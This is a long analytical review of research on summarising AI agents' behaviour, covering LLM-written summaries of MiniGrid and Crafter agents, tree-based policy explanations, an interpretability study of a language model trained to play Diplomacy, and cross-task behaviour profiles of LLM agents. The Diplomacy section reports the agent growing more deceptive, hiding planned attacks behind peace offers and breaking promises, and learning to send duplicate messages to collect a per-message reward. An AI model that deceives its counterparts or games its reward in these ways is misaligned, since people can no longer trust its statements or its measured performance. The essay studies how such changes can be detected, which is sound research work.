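Three of the MiniGrid agents had to pick up a key and open a door within 70 steps. The goal-directed agent had a wide view, the short-sighted agent saw only a three-by-three area, and the third acted at random. According to the language model's summary, the goal-directed agent finished runs efficiently, "averaging 15–25 steps with near-maximal cumulative rewards".

The first half of this claim is accurate. In 500 test runs, the agent averaged 20.25 steps and opened the door 93% of the time. The other 7% of runs lasted the full 70 steps, so the successful ones averaged (20.25 − 0.07 × 70) / 0.93, or 16.5 steps. The second half somewhat overstates the rewards, which averaged 0.73, or about 0.78 counting only successful runs, against a maximum close to 1. The full summary describes rewards as "often nearing the maximum", but the shortened version in the paper drops "often".

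Other claims in the full summary hold up less well:

| Claim about the goal-directed agent | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The analysis covers 70 runs | The researchers recorded 50 runs, and 70 is the step limit |
| There is no evidence of the agent getting stuck | At a 7% failure rate, three or four of the 50 runs would fail |
| The agent has a limited range of vision | According to the preprint, it can see every square in front of it |
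| It turns towards the nearest key or door | The success rate is consistent with this but doesn't test it |

The claim about vision probably came from the prompt, which included a note that the agent might see only part of the grid. The short-sighted agent's summary used almost the same words about its "immediate field of vision", so the claim wouldn't help a reader tell the two agents apart. The claim also led the model to suggest giving a wider field of vision to the agent that already had one.

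The short-sighted agent's summary also described it as finding keys and doors "efficiently". But the agent failed in 23% of runs, more than three times as often as the other, and its successful runs averaged about 37 steps. Someone choosing between the agents would need those figures, because the summaries describe both agents in similarly positive terms.

The model correctly reported that the random MiniGrid agent had no clear strategy. It did worse with the random Crafter agent, which it called "predictable", criticised for failing to learn from its mistakes, and described as often doing nothing. This agent chose among Crafter's 17 actions with equal probability, so it should have done nothing only about 6% of the time. A reader would conclude that the agent had a poor strategy, although it had none. The prompt included an instruction to look for consistent patterns across runs, which may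 have encouraged the model to find some.

Admoni and colleagues also checked claims from the summaries against performance figures, but these figures can't confirm or refute most claims about strategy. For example, the paper cites more variable run lengths as evidence of "occasional inefficiency" in an agent that dodges moving obstacles. But the results table gives only average lengths, and this agent's rewards varied less than those of most other MiniGrid agents.

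### What the experts agreed with

The main test of accuracy compared the language model's summaries with those of six graduate students experienced in reinforcement learning. For each agent assigned to them, the students watched a 120-second video and wrote a summary, following the same guidelines as the model. The researchers broke all the summaries into single claims and matched them by hand, giving half a point for a partial match.

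Recall is the share of an expert's claims that also appear in the model's summary. Precision is the share of the model's claims that the expert agreed with, counting partial agreement as half. To measure it, the experts also judged claims by the model that they hadn't made themselves. If an expert fully agreed with ten of the model's 13 claims and partly with one, precision would be 10.5/13, or 0.81. The table shows averages over three experts for each agent.

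| Agent | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Key and door, goal-directed | 0.687 | 0.864 |
| Key and door, short-sighted | 0.878 | 0.839 |
| Moving obstacles | 0.739 | 0.769 |
| Gap in a strip of lava | 0.794 | 0.811 |
| Red door, then blue door | 0.871 | 0.834 |
| Crossing a room with walls | 0.914 | 0.795 |
| Crafter, trained | 0.931 | 0.871 |
| Crafter, random | 0.902 | 0.929 |
| All agents | 0.840 | 0.839 |

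The paper describes recall and precision as "consistently above 0.8". That is true of the overall averages, but four of the eight agents scored below 0.8 on one measure or both. (Three of the averages in the table also don't match the individual experts' scores, though correcting them would change the overall figures by less than 0.01.)

Recall was lowest for the goal-directed agent. Its summary covered 50% of one expert's claims, 64% of another's and 92% of the third's. Recall therefore depends heavily on which experts take part, and three per agent is too few for a stable average.

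Precision in this test measures agreement with experts who watched two minutes of video, not with the policy itself. If an agent steps into lava once in 200 runs, the video will probably not show it, and the experts may accept a claim that the agent always avoids lava. They may also reject a true claim about something that happened only in the runs given to the model. The shared guidelines probably also raised the scores, because they directed both the experts and the model to the same kinds of behaviour.

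The summary with the highest precision described a random agent as predictable. The experts' agreement is therefore weak evidence that a summary describes the policy correctly. It is better evidence that the model writes roughly what a trained observer would write after a short look.

### Words that come from the captions

All the experts rejected the claim that the agent that had to cross a room "frequently checks for walls". The claim probably arose because the captions mentioned walls whenever they were in view. Repeated mentions can make it look as if the agent keeps checking for walls, although the video shows it just walking past them.

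Captions can also omit important details. If the captions in the lava example described the key and the door but not the lava, the agent would appear to take long detours across an empty floor, and the language model might call it inefficient or exploratory. Readers couldn't detect the mistake from the text, and the other nine candidate summaries would have the same gap.

Accurate captions are easy to produce in MiniGrid and Crafter because the program can read the exact state of the game. A robot with a camera would need a vision model to describe each scene, and any errors in those descriptions would pass into the summary. Admoni and colleagues acknowledge that the method depends on captions written for each environment, and they expect vision-language models to take over the captioning.

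### Three in four people preferred the text

The researchers then compared the text with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips in a study of 192 people recruited online. In the first task, each person watched a two-minute video of the goal-directed or the short-sighted agent, then rated both kinds of summary. The text scored higher on all eight rating questions, and 75.5% of people said it helped them better understand the agent's overall behaviour.

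The order of events favoured the text, because it offered something new to people who had just watched the agent for two minutes, while more clips could add little. One of the eight questions even asked whether the summary gave insights that weren't apparent from the video.

People's comments explain the preference, but they are also a reason for caution, because what people liked most about the text was often something they couldn't check. One participant praised the text because it "describes information that isn't visible in the video". Another liked that it explained why the agent turned at odd moments. But the language model was given only the captions, actions and rewards, not the network or its Q-values, so its reasons were guesses. A third participant reported learning that the agent always turned right at walls. The short-sighted agent's summary mentioned a "right-wall method", but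 the agent's success rate and average run length can't confirm that it used one.

### More confidence, but no clear gain in accuracy

In the second task, people saw either text or clips and matched each summary to one of three 20-second videos. They did this three times.

| Agent in the summary | Accuracy with text or clips | Confidence with text or clips |
|---|---|---|
| Goal-directed | No significant difference (p = 0.31) | No significant difference (p = 0.54) |
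| Random | No significant difference (p = 0.41) | No significant difference (p = 0.58) |
| Short-sighted | No significant difference (p = 0.39) | Higher with text (p = 0.0008) |

The papers describe the text as performing "equally well or better" on this task, but these results don't support "better", and they don't prove that the two formats are equally good. The odds ratios were 0.58, 0.76 and 1.39, so neither format was ahead for all three agents. An odds ratio of 0.58 would turn 80% accuracy into 70%, and a study with about 96 people per format could easily miss a difference of that size.

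The choice of agents also made the task easier than it looks. Guessing among three videos would be right 33% of the time, but the random agent is easy to spot in 20 seconds because it repeatedly opens and closes doors and drops keys for no reason. If it was one of the wrong answers, someone with a summary of a purposeful agent could rule it out and have a 50% chance of guessing correctly between the other two. A summary also needs very little detail to identify the random agent. Comparing two competent agents with different priorities, like those in the reward-bar studies, would have been a harder test and closer to the choice a buyer faces.

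The reported comparison doesn't separate people who chose the right video from people who chose the wrong one, so it's unclear whether the rise in confidence for the short-sighted agent was a benefit. The text helped people recognise that they were right if the rise came mainly from the first group, but if it came equally from both, the text also made some people surer of a mistake.

The difference would matter at work, because confident people check less. Suppose 100 operators read text and another 100 watch clips, 70 in each group understand the agent correctly, and confidence is unrelated to being right. If 40 of those who watch clips are confident enough to skip a check, 12 of them will act on a mistake. If 60 of those who read text skip it, 18 will, which is 50% more unchecked mistakes with the same accuracy. Higher confidence shouldn't count in favour of these text summaries until a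 study shows that it tracks accuracy.

### Giving the language model rules instead of a record

Language models may invent less if a program first works out the agent's rules. In *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025) used DAGGER to copy an agent's policy into a decision tree. For each decision, their program follows the tree from the top to a leaf and uses a template to list the questions and answers along the way. A language model then explains the decision from this list.

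These are explanations of single decisions, not summaries of a strategy. But the researchers also tested a version that gave the language model a sample of states and actions, much as SySLLM does, and another that gave it neither the sample nor the tree.

The experiment used a simulated rescue mission in which an engineer clears rubble and a medic treats victims. Some agents cleared rubble as soon as they found it, while others explored every room first. The hardest cases were moments when both strategies led to the same action. For agents that explored first, explanations from the tree named the right strategy in 90% of these cases. Explanations based on the sample of states and actions, or on no information about the agent's behaviour, never did. They reflected GPT-4's default assumption that a rescuer would clear rubble straight away. Each figure comes from only 20 cases, but the difference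 is large.

This finding is a problem for SySLLM, because most of its agents did what anyone would expect. A language model could guess from the task description alone that an agent in a room with lava avoids the lava. The expert test didn't include summaries written without the agent's record, so we don't know how much of the 84% recall came from such guesses. The summary of the random MiniGrid agent shows that GPT-4 Turbo did use the record when behaviour was far from normal. An agent with an unusual but orderly strategy would be a better test.

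Zhang and colleagues also asked 29 people to predict the agent's next move. The odds of a correct prediction were 14 times as high with explanations from the tree as with explanations from the sample of states and actions, and four times as high as with no explanation. If 80% of predictions were right with the tree, for example, 22% would be right with the sample and 50% with no explanation. Explanations from the sample may therefore have made people's predictions worse, although the researchers' hypotheses didn't include that comparison.

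Even so, people showed no significant preference for explanations from the tree over those from the sample. Some admitted in interviews that an explanation didn't fit the agent's strategy but still rated it as good or better, because it could have been true of a different agent. When the researchers asked people to mark invented facts, they found no significant relationship between what people marked and what was invented. The estimate is too imprecise to support the researchers' conclusion that people can't reliably detect inventions, but it gives no reason to rely on readers to catch them.

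The tree also has drawbacks. It needs structured facts as input and can't work from images. A single path through it explains only the current decision. When agents that cleared rubble right away were about to reach an immediate goal, the language model predicted their next action correctly in 40% of cases with an explanation based on the tree and 75% with one based on the sample. To summarise a whole strategy, the language model would have to read the whole tree, which can have hundreds of nodes. The tree is only a copy of the agent's strategy, and *Explaining Agent Behavior with Large Language Models* (2023), which describes an earlier form of the method, stresses that the path contains rules the agent "may" have used.

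In Terra and colleagues' system for antennas, the language model only translated the user's question. The system's sentences were more reliable than SySLLM's but much harder to read.

### Newer models and claims that can be counted

SySLLM's results come from GPT-4 Turbo, which is an old model as of late 2026. A newer model would probably not confuse the number of runs with the step limit, and with a larger input limit it could read all five Crafter runs together. To measure the improvement, researchers would need to give both models the same captions and prompts. Zhang and colleagues did this with four language models, and explanations from the tree ranked best in most comparisons. But another language model ranked them, and all four models date from the GPT-4 period or earlier.

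A better language model would still depend on the captions and could still treat a hint in the prompt as a fact about the agent. Its mistakes might also be harder to notice.

Admoni and colleagues suggest attaching clips from the agent's record to each pattern in the summary, so that readers can see the behaviour. This would expose claims with no basis. But a clip shows only that something happened at least once, and a program can usually find one example of almost anything in 1,000 steps.

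Readers would learn more from a count. For the "right-wall method", a program could find every step where the agent faced a wall and record which way it turned. The summary could keep its sentence about the method, with the figure beside it, if the agent turned right at 180 of 200 walls, but should drop the sentence if the agent turned right at only 110.

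## Summaries of language models learning to play Diplomacy

A claim that a language model has become more deceptive is harder to check than a count of turns at a wall, because deception may only show up over many moves. *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Yan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tests claims like this in the board game Diplomacy. It examines how a language model's play changes during reinforcement learning, whereas a behaviour profile describes a finished model.

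### The game and the transcripts

In Diplomacy, seven players each control one of the great powers of Europe before the First World War. They compete for 34 supply centres, each of which can maintain one army or fleet. Every turn, players exchange messages, in public or in private, and then submit their orders at the same time. A unit that attacks alone can't dislodge a defender, so players need support from others. But promises aren't binding, and an ally may attack instead.

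The agent always played France. Yan and colleagues collected 6,400 trajectories from two training runs, one in which the agent kept improving and one in which it stopped improving. They analysed 1,800 trajectories in detail, 900 from each run. The transcript of one trajectory has about 50,000 *tokens*, the words and pieces of words that a language model reads and writes. At 250 words a minute, a person would need more than 4,000 hours to read all 1,800 transcripts.

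### Two ways to find a change

The researchers wanted short hypotheses, such as that ultimatums become more common with training. They produced them in two ways.

In the first, a language model turned each transcript into a timeline of the game, with exact quotations from the agent's messages and diary. It then summarised the timelines from each training batch, 36 at a time. Finally, a language model read the batch summaries and proposed 10 to 20 hypotheses about what had changed. As with SySLLM's staged summaries, later stages cannot recover details that an earlier stage left out.

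The second way uses a *sparse autoencoder*, a network that splits a language model's internal activity into separate features. When the model reads a token, its activity at a given layer is a long list of numbers, *a*. The autoencoder rewrites this list as a sum:

a ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

Each *d* is a fixed pattern of activity that the autoencoder has learned, and each *f* is the strength of that pattern at this token. "Sparse" means that nearly all the strengths are zero. On the word "Emperor", for example, a feature for royal titles might have a strength of 4 and one for Napoleon a strength of 2.5, while almost all the others are zero. Yan and colleagues used an existing autoencoder for Google's Gemma 3 model, which splits lists of 5,376 numbers into about 262,000 features. The method has four steps:

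1. Gemma reads the transcripts, and the autoencoder records the active features at each token the agent wrote.
2. A program adds up each feature's strength over a transcript and checks whether the totals rise or fall with training.
3. A language model reads the passages where a feature is strongest and describes what they have in common. It also rates how interesting the feature is.
4. A language model groups related features and writes one hypothesis for each group. Yan and colleagues call this step *Meta-Autointerp*.

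Step 2 uses *Spearman correlation*, which compares rankings. A feature scores 1 if its total rises with every batch and −1 if it falls with every batch. If the totals in five successive batches are 2, 3, 5, 4 and 9, only the third and fourth are out of order, and the correlation is 0.9. About 60% of features rose with training, but this may partly reflect longer transcripts, since totals can rise just because the agent writes more.

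Gemma didn't play the games, so its features show how another model processes the agent's text. They aren't evidence of what the agent was computing when it wrote that text.

### What each method noticed

Most hypotheses from the summaries were about strategy, such as more deception, more risk-taking and more attacks on Germany. The features captured details of wording that the summaries missed. As training went on, the agent increasingly wrote as if it were Napoleon, used royal titles, switched to foreign languages and corrected itself mid-thought.

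One pair of features revealed a side effect of the reward. The agent earned 0.02 points for each message it sent during movement phases, and it learned to send duplicates. It also began to write duplicate diary entries, which earned nothing. A simple text search confirmed both behaviors, so this finding doesn't depend on how anyone interprets the features.

Another feature that separated the two training runs tracked whether the agent correctly used the tool that ends a phase of the game. In the successful run, this feature changed sharply from batch 6, three batches before the rewards of the two runs diverged. A developer watching this feature could have stopped the other run early, but the researchers found the signal in hindsight and had only one run of each kind.

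### What three developers found helpful

In the first of three tests, three developers of the Diplomacy training environment rated 54 hypotheses. Fourteen came from the summaries, 20 from single features and 20 from grouped features. Each hypothesis came with three examples, and the developers didn't know which method had produced it. They answered yes or no about each one on whether it was clear enough to apply to new cases and whether it helped them understand how behaviour changed.

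Hypotheses from the summaries got the highest ratings. They were rated helpful in 90% of answers and clear in 86%, compared with 85% and 83% for grouped features and 63% and 72% for single features.

The helpfulness question also asked whether the developers would want to explore the hypothesis further, so a surprising claim could get a "yes" even if it was false. The developers knew the game and the training system well, so they may have understood hypotheses that would mean little to anyone else.

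### Early or late?

The second test measured whether a hypothesis helped a language model tell early play from late play. Each judge received two excerpts of 250 tokens (roughly 190 words), one from the first five batches of training and one from the last five. It picked the one that came later (or earlier), first without a hypothesis and then, in a separate query, with one. Yan and colleagues used three judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5 Mini and Grok 4.1 Fast, and pooled their answers.

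They measured *uplift*, which is accuracy with the hypothesis minus accuracy without it. To check whether an uplift could be luck, they used McNemar's test, which uses only the answers that changed. Suppose a hypothesis turns 30 wrong answers into right ones and 10 right answers into wrong ones. If it made no real difference, the 40 changes should split about evenly, and a split as uneven as 30 to 10 would be very unlikely.

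By this measure, 3 of 14 hypotheses from the summaries (21%) helped significantly, compared with 9 of 20 from single features (45%) and 26 of 29 from grouped features (90%). One hypothesis, that the agent corrects itself more often, raised accuracy by 53 percentage points.

One reason these percentages are hard to interpret is the way the excerpts were chosen. For a hypothesis that a behaviour increased, the late excerpt came from passages chosen for showing that behaviour, while the early excerpt was random. Suppose 2% of excerpts mention Napoleon, both early and late in training. The late excerpt in each pair would always mention him, but the early one would do so in only 2% of pairs. A judge who has read that such mentions increase would be right in 98% of pairs and could guess in the rest, for an accuracy of 99%, although nothing had changed. The hypotheses may well be true, since the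 features were selected because they did change, but this test mostly shows that a judge can recognise the behaviour.

When the researchers instead drew both excerpts at random, the average uplift fell only from 8 points to 7 for features and stayed at 8.3 for summaries. These averages don't separate out the grouped features, five of which had uplifts of 34 to 53 points with the chosen excerpts. Summaries and features also seem to have helped about equally on average, which is hard to reconcile with the gap between 21% and 45%.

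The other problem may explain part of that gap. According to the paper, the judges saw 50 pairs for each hypothesis, which gives 150 pooled answers. One hypothesis from the summaries, that the agent proposes pacts while secretly planning to attack, had an uplift of 26.7 points and a p-value of 0.653. With 150 answers, an uplift that large would have a p-value of about 0.001 or less, so the reported value fits only a much smaller sample. Some hypotheses from the summaries may therefore have failed because the researchers had too few excerpts to test them.

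The judges' agreement rose from 0.04 without hypotheses to 0.61 with them, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Yan and colleagues take this as a sign that the hypotheses contained real information, but judges would also agree more if the hypothesis and the choice of excerpt together gave away the answer.

Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, found a similar leak in tests of text classifiers where language models replaced people. To stop the models from using general knowledge, the testers replaced class names such as "surgeon" with labels such as "Class 0". An "explanation" that only revealed which name belonged to which label then scored higher than every genuine method. Poché and colleagues recommend including such a leak as a baseline. For Diplomacy, researchers could invent a hypothesis that mentions of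 Norway increase, choose late excerpts that mention Norway, and see how much accuracy rises.

### The same question for people

The third test gave people a similar task. Yan and colleagues recruited 32 volunteers, who spent about ten minutes each and had a chance to win $25. Each person answered up to ten questions about which of two excerpts came later in training. Five questions showed the excerpts without a hypothesis, and the other five showed the same excerpts with a hypothesis. The study covered 18 hypotheses, 12 from grouped features and six from summaries, and collected 277 answers.

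Without a hypothesis, people were right 48% of the time, no better than guessing. Accuracy was higher with eight of the 18 hypotheses and lower with the other ten. The table shows these results alongside those of the earlier tests.

| Source of the hypotheses | Developers' "helpful" ratings | Significantly helped model judges | People scored above 48% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 90% | 3 of 14 | 1 of 6 |
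| Single features | 63% | 9 of 20 | not tested |
| Grouped features | 85% | 26 of 29 | 7 of 12 |

The hypotheses that developers rated most helpful did worst in both prediction tests. This result is the basis for the paper's warning that hypotheses that seem helpful may be "worse than useless" to people. Similarly, SySLLM's readers preferred its text but did not get better at identifying agents.

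Here are some of the individual results:

| Behaviour said to change | Source | People's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Dividing the map into "mine" and "yours" | Features | 100% |
| Focusing attacks on Germany | Summaries | 89% |
| Writing like an emperor | Features | 83% |
| Proposing formal non-aggression pacts | Features | 33% |
| Hiding planned attacks behind peace offers | Summaries | 25% |
| Using foreign languages | Features | 20% |
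| Struggling less with the tool for submitting orders | Summaries | 0% |

The hypothesis about foreign languages had very different effects on people and model judges. It raised the model judges' accuracy by 34 points. Yan and colleagues explain that several of the pairs people saw contained no foreign language, so the hypothesis gave them nothing to look for in those pairs.

The evidence that any single hypothesis does harm is weak. If about half of the 277 answers came with a hypothesis, each hypothesis received only about eight answers. Even a hypothesis that made no difference would score 25% or less about one time in six. The paper describes a comparison on identical pairs, but every reported uplift equals a hypothesis's accuracy minus 48%, the overall accuracy without a hypothesis. So the foreign-language pairs may have misled people just as much before they read the hypothesis. Averaged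 over all 18 hypotheses, accuracy was 48.5%, almost the same as without one.

Hypotheses that said something decreased with training may also have confused people. There were three, about early eliminations, tool errors and trouble submitting orders, and all scored 25% or less. To use them, a reader had to pick the excerpt *without* the problem as the later one, but some people may have picked the excerpt that matched the description. Two of the three came from the summaries. Excluding all three raises average accuracy from 57% to 60% for grouped features and from 32% to 42% for summaries.

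A larger experiment gives firmer evidence that people's sense of understanding a program can differ from their ability to predict it. In *Perceived System Predictability*, Schuff, Adel and Vu (2026) had 200 people predict the output of a program that labels sentences as positive or negative. People found the program more predictable when coloured highlighting showed the influence of each word than when a bar chart showed the same information, but the format didn't significantly affect their accuracy. Adding randomness to the program made their predictions worse without making it feel less predictable. Higher trust was associated with lower accuracy. The program was far simpler than a Diplomacy player, but its explanations showed the actual rule it used, so inaccurate explanations can't account for the mismatch.

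### Putting the hypotheses in a prompt

Yan and colleagues also tried using the hypotheses as advice. They took a Qwen3 model that had not trained on the game and added ten behaviours to its instructions for playing France, such as issuing ultimatums and building coalitions. Its average score rose 14.2%, from 38.20 to 43.65.

The p-value reported for this gain, 0.006, doesn't match the experiment as described, which had ten games with the added advice and ten without. It fits the reported averages and spreads only if there were 20 games of each kind. With ten of each, the p-value would be slightly above 0.05, the usual threshold for significance.

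The percentage also depends on how the score works. In earlier experiments with language models playing Diplomacy, Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025), in *Democratizing Diplomacy*, used this formula:

score = last year alive + supply centres + years left over after a win

Three of the researchers, including Duffy, worked on both studies. The published scores imply that years count from 1900, so a player who survives to the 1925 limit with 13 centres scores 25 + 13 = 38. If the later study used the same formula and limit, and France always survived, then 25 points of every score came from survival, and the remaining points rose 41%, from 13.20 to 18.65.

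It is less clear that the hypotheses caused the gain. The added text was long and included three sample passages from the transcripts for each behaviour, some of which didn't fit their headings. One passage under calculated risk-taking contained the instruction to "secure safe moves, avoid early conflict". According to the paper, all ten behaviours came from grouped features, but two of them, attacking Germany and taking risks, closely match hypotheses from the summaries. In the test with people, accuracy was below 48% for three of the ten behaviours, including 22% for risk-taking, so a description can evidently be part of good advice without helping anyone recognise later play.

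The gain might also come from encouraging the agent to attack. Duffy and colleagues had found that language models often waste turns by leaving their units where they are. With a more aggressive prompt, a small model playing France won nine games out of ten instead of three. They wrote that prompt by hand, without analysing training runs. To show that the hypotheses add something, researchers would have to compare them with a prompt that gives only general encouragement to attack and has the same length and number of sample passages.

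### Judging a strategy from 190 words

An excerpt of 250 tokens is about 0.5% of a transcript. It can show that the agent calls itself an emperor, but it is usually too short to show a plan. Suppose France promises in spring to stay out of Burgundy, a region on the German border, and invades it in autumn. An excerpt centred on the promise contains only a friendly message, which an honest France would also have written. A short excerpt also cannot show that the agent has become better at surviving the first few years.

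Yan and colleagues suspect that the short excerpts put the summaries at a particular disadvantage, because hypotheses from the summaries tend to describe higher-level behaviour. The individual results partly support this. The only hypothesis from the summaries that helped people was about Germany, which can appear by name in a short excerpt, while the hypotheses about deception and risk-taking did badly. But trouble with submitting orders should also be visible in a short excerpt, and nobody answered correctly with that hypothesis, so the length of the excerpts can't be the whole explanation.

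A fairer test would use evidence that fits the claim. For deception, researchers could adapt a method from Duffy and colleagues, who had one language model find the promises in France's messages and another check them against France's next orders. In eight games, an untrained Qwen3 model broke 34% of its promises not to attack and 74% of its promises of support. The researchers could calculate the same percentages for the first and last five batches of training. They would have to follow each promise for longer than one set of orders, since a betrayal may come later. They would also have to separate lies from mistakes, because the game rejected 6% to 14% of the models' orders as invalid.

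People and model judges could then compare pairs of longer extracts, each containing all the messages between France and one neighbour over a year and the orders that followed. Both extracts should come from randomly chosen games, with the same number of pairs for every hypothesis. Half the participants would see a hypothesis and half would not, and the researchers would compare their answers pair by pair. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) has already tested people and model judges with and without explanations. The test should also include some false hypotheses, to show how much accuracy rises when people and judges merely follow a hint.

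Running the test with short excerpts as well would show what went wrong with the summaries. If the deception hypothesis helped people when they read a year of play but not when they read 190 words, the excerpts were too short. If it helped in neither case, even though the agent did break more promises late in training, the hypothesis was true but too vague to use.

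## Profiles of how a language model behaves across tasks

Yan and colleagues studied how one model changed during training. Someone choosing between finished models instead needs a short profile of how agents built on each model tend to act. The profile is only useful if those tendencies carry over to new tasks.

### A shared set of labels

Researchers need common terms to compare agents. *How to Interpret Agent Behavior* (Gao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) proposes a set of categories called Act-ONOMY, first released in May 2026. Its three levels contain 10 actions (such as planning, reasoning and executing), 46 sub-actions and 120 narrower "leaf" categories.

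Gao and colleagues began with an existing theory of language-model agents and added categories based on 565 sentences about what agents do, taken from 20 research papers. A language model suggested a category for each sentence, and six of the researchers reviewed the suggestions. The categories therefore reflect how researchers write about agents. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that papers may describe what an agent was designed to do and leave out small behaviours that are visible only in transcripts.

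A language model labels each transcript by picking out short quotations that show a behaviour and assigning each one a category at all three levels. For example, it labels "Let's submit the changes" as executing, then terminating, then ending the run with a submission. Readers can check each label against its quotation.

Gao and colleagues measured reliability with *Cohen's kappa*, which corrects for agreement by chance:

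κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Two people who labelled 90 quotations chose the same action for 85.9% of them. With chance agreement of about 24%, that gives a kappa of 0.81.

| Level | Two people | One person and a model | Three models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action | 0.81 | 0.66–0.79 | 0.76 |
| Sub-action | 0.44 | 0.56–0.64 | 0.71 |
| Leaf | 0.27 | 0.27–0.33 | 0.65 |

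Although the columns come from different samples, they clearly show that the ten actions are reliable enough for comparing agents and the leaf categories aren't. Models agree with one another on leaf categories much more than people do, but this may only mean that the models share habits. The figures for the three models also cover only quotations that all three picked out, so they don't measure disagreement about what counts as a behaviour.

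In a first comparison of profiles, reasoning made up 24.0% of the labels for HyperAgent and 15.7% for SWE-agent, two systems that repair software. Profiles from different samples of the same system's runs were much more alike than profiles of different systems. However, each profile describes a whole system on particular tasks. A third system, which solves maths problems, did more evaluating, perhaps partly because it was instructed to verify answers.

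### From 345,667 runs to 27,803

In *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents*, Zhao, Gao and colleagues (2026) try to isolate the model's contribution to an agent's behaviour. Three of the researchers also worked on Act-ONOMY. They collected 345,667 trajectories from 21 public benchmarks and sorted them into 12 kinds of task, such as dialogue, web use and software engineering. The runs used many different *harnesses*, the software that connects a model to its tools and runs it step by step.

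| Reason for leaving runs out | Runs |
|---|---|
| Model outside the study, such as a version trained for one task | 63,485 |
| Result recorded without a transcript | 18,294 |
| Too short, or no real action by the agent | 44,309 |
| Several agents in one run | 2,162 |
| Branching run, or unknown task or harness | 3,621 |
| Too few comparable runs, or a model with only one kind of task | 34,049 |
| More than 30 runs for the same model, task and harness | 151,944 |

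Filtering left 27,803 trajectories from 80 models and 50 harnesses. It excluded runs with several agents, so the profiles don't show how a model behaves in a team. They also give little information about quick jobs, because a run needed at least five steps to be included.

The sampling also affects what "average behaviour" means. The researchers tried to balance successful and failed runs within each combination of model, task and harness. A model that failed in 30 of 300 runs could have 15 failures among the 30 runs sampled, so failed runs would have five times their normal weight in its profile.

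### Removing the effects of task and harness

Zhao and colleagues calculated 318 features for each run, 211 of which describe actions. A language model, GPT-OSS-120B, labelled each step with Act-ONOMY categories, and a program then measured how often each action occurred, when in the run it occurred, which actions occurred together, and which followed which. The other 107 features, such as the share of pronouns or polite words, describe the agent's wording.

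A coding task may require more planning than a conversation, and a harness may instruct every model to plan. The researchers therefore modelled each feature as a sum:

feature = overall average + task effect + harness effect + model effect + remainder

They estimated all the effects together, subtracted the task and harness effects, and added back the average amount subtracted. Suppose planning makes up 30% of the labels in a run. If the task adds 5 percentage points, the harness adds 8, and the average amount subtracted is 4, the corrected figure is 30 − 5 − 8 + 4 = 21%.

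Including the model effect prevents a model's habits from being attributed to a harness used mostly by that model. But a sum of separate effects can't represent a harness that affects models differently. If a harness makes one model plan more and has no effect on another, some of that difference will remain in the corrected figures.

### Three filters

A feature had to pass three tests to count as a trait. The share of planning labels passed all of them.

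**Stability within a task.** For each model and task, the program splits the runs into two random halves and averages the feature in each. It then calculates *r*, the correlation between the two sets of averages, and corrects for the smaller samples:

stability = 2r / (1 + r)

For planning, r is about 0.92, so stability is 0.96. The minimum is 0.7.

**Consistency across tasks.** For each pair of tasks, the program checks whether the models that plan most in one also plan most in the other. The correlation averages 0.52 over all pairs, with a minimum of 0.3.

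**Difference between models.** The last test measures how much of the remaining variation lies between models:

share = variance between models / (variance between models + variance within models)

This share is 0.24 for planning, against a minimum of 0.10.

Of the 318 features, 179 passed the first test, 118 of those passed the second, and 79 of those passed the third. The final set has 31 features about actions and 48 about wording.

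These tests can't detect a labelling error that recurs in every run. When a person labelled 56 steps from eight of the runs, kappa between the person and GPT-OSS-120B was only 0.30. The model found planning in 22 steps and reasoning in 18, while the person found them in 11 and 8. If the model mistakes a phrase for planning, any agent that often uses it will have a stable and consistent "planning" score.

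### Six factors

*Factor analysis* finds groups of features that rise and fall together across models and combines each group into one score. Zhao and colleagues found two factors for actions and four for wording. Across models, scores on each factor have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

| Factor | What a high score means | High-scoring models | Low-scoring models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planful | States the next step at almost every turn | Claude Sonnet 4.6, Kimi K3 | GPT-5.1, o4-mini |
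| Deliberate | Analyses what it has observed before acting | Kimi K2.7 Code, Llama 3.1 70B | Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5 nano |
| Talkative | Writes full sentences instead of terse notes | GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 405B | GPT-5 Codex, GPT-5.1 Codex |
| Responsible | Uses "we", "you" and "please" | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o | Qwen3.6 27B, Qwen3.7 Plus |
| Energetic | Narrates its checks, with words like "great" | DeepSeek V3.2 Exp, MiniMax M2.1 | GPT-5.6, Kimi K3 |
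| Absolutist | Uses "not", "never" and "always" | Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek V3.2 | GPT-5.6, MiniMax M2.1 |

Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, scores 2.0 on planful, −1.1 on deliberate and −1.3 on responsible. It keeps stating what it will do next, but writes relatively little analysis and seldom addresses the reader as a partner. The factor names can mislead. A low "responsible" score reflects pronouns and politeness and does not measure whether the model is safe.

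The two action factors are also less informative than they seem, because 20 of the 31 action features count planning or reasoning in some way. A model that plans at every step must score high on planning after an evaluation, planning after a decision and planning late in the run, so these features would be correlated for any set of agents.

### Forecasting a new task or a single run

For planning, the consistency of 0.52 means that the models' averages on one task account for about 27% (0.52²) of the variation between models on another. Averaging over several tasks should give a better forecast. If every pair of tasks had a correlation of 0.52, a model's average over five tasks would correlate at about 0.66 with its average on a sixth, accounting for 44% of the variation. The true figures are probably a little lower, because the researchers selected features that did well on these same data.

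A profile is a fair guide to which of two models plans more on average, but a poor guide to how much a model will plan in a single run. About 76% of the variation in planning is between runs of the same model, even after correcting for task and harness, so knowing which model is running would reduce the typical forecast error by only about 13%. The reduction would be largest for the use of "we", at 29%.

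Zhao and colleagues also repeated the whole analysis 12 times, leaving out one kind of task each time. The two action factors were almost unchanged. The absolutist factor changed considerably without software engineering and had no counterpart without dialogue. This shows that most of the factors don't depend on a single kind of task, but it doesn't test whether the scores predict behaviour on a new kind, because the researchers didn't compare the models' scores with their behaviour on the omitted task. The researchers could test this with the same data by ranking the models on 11 kinds of task and checking how well the ranking holds on the twelfth.

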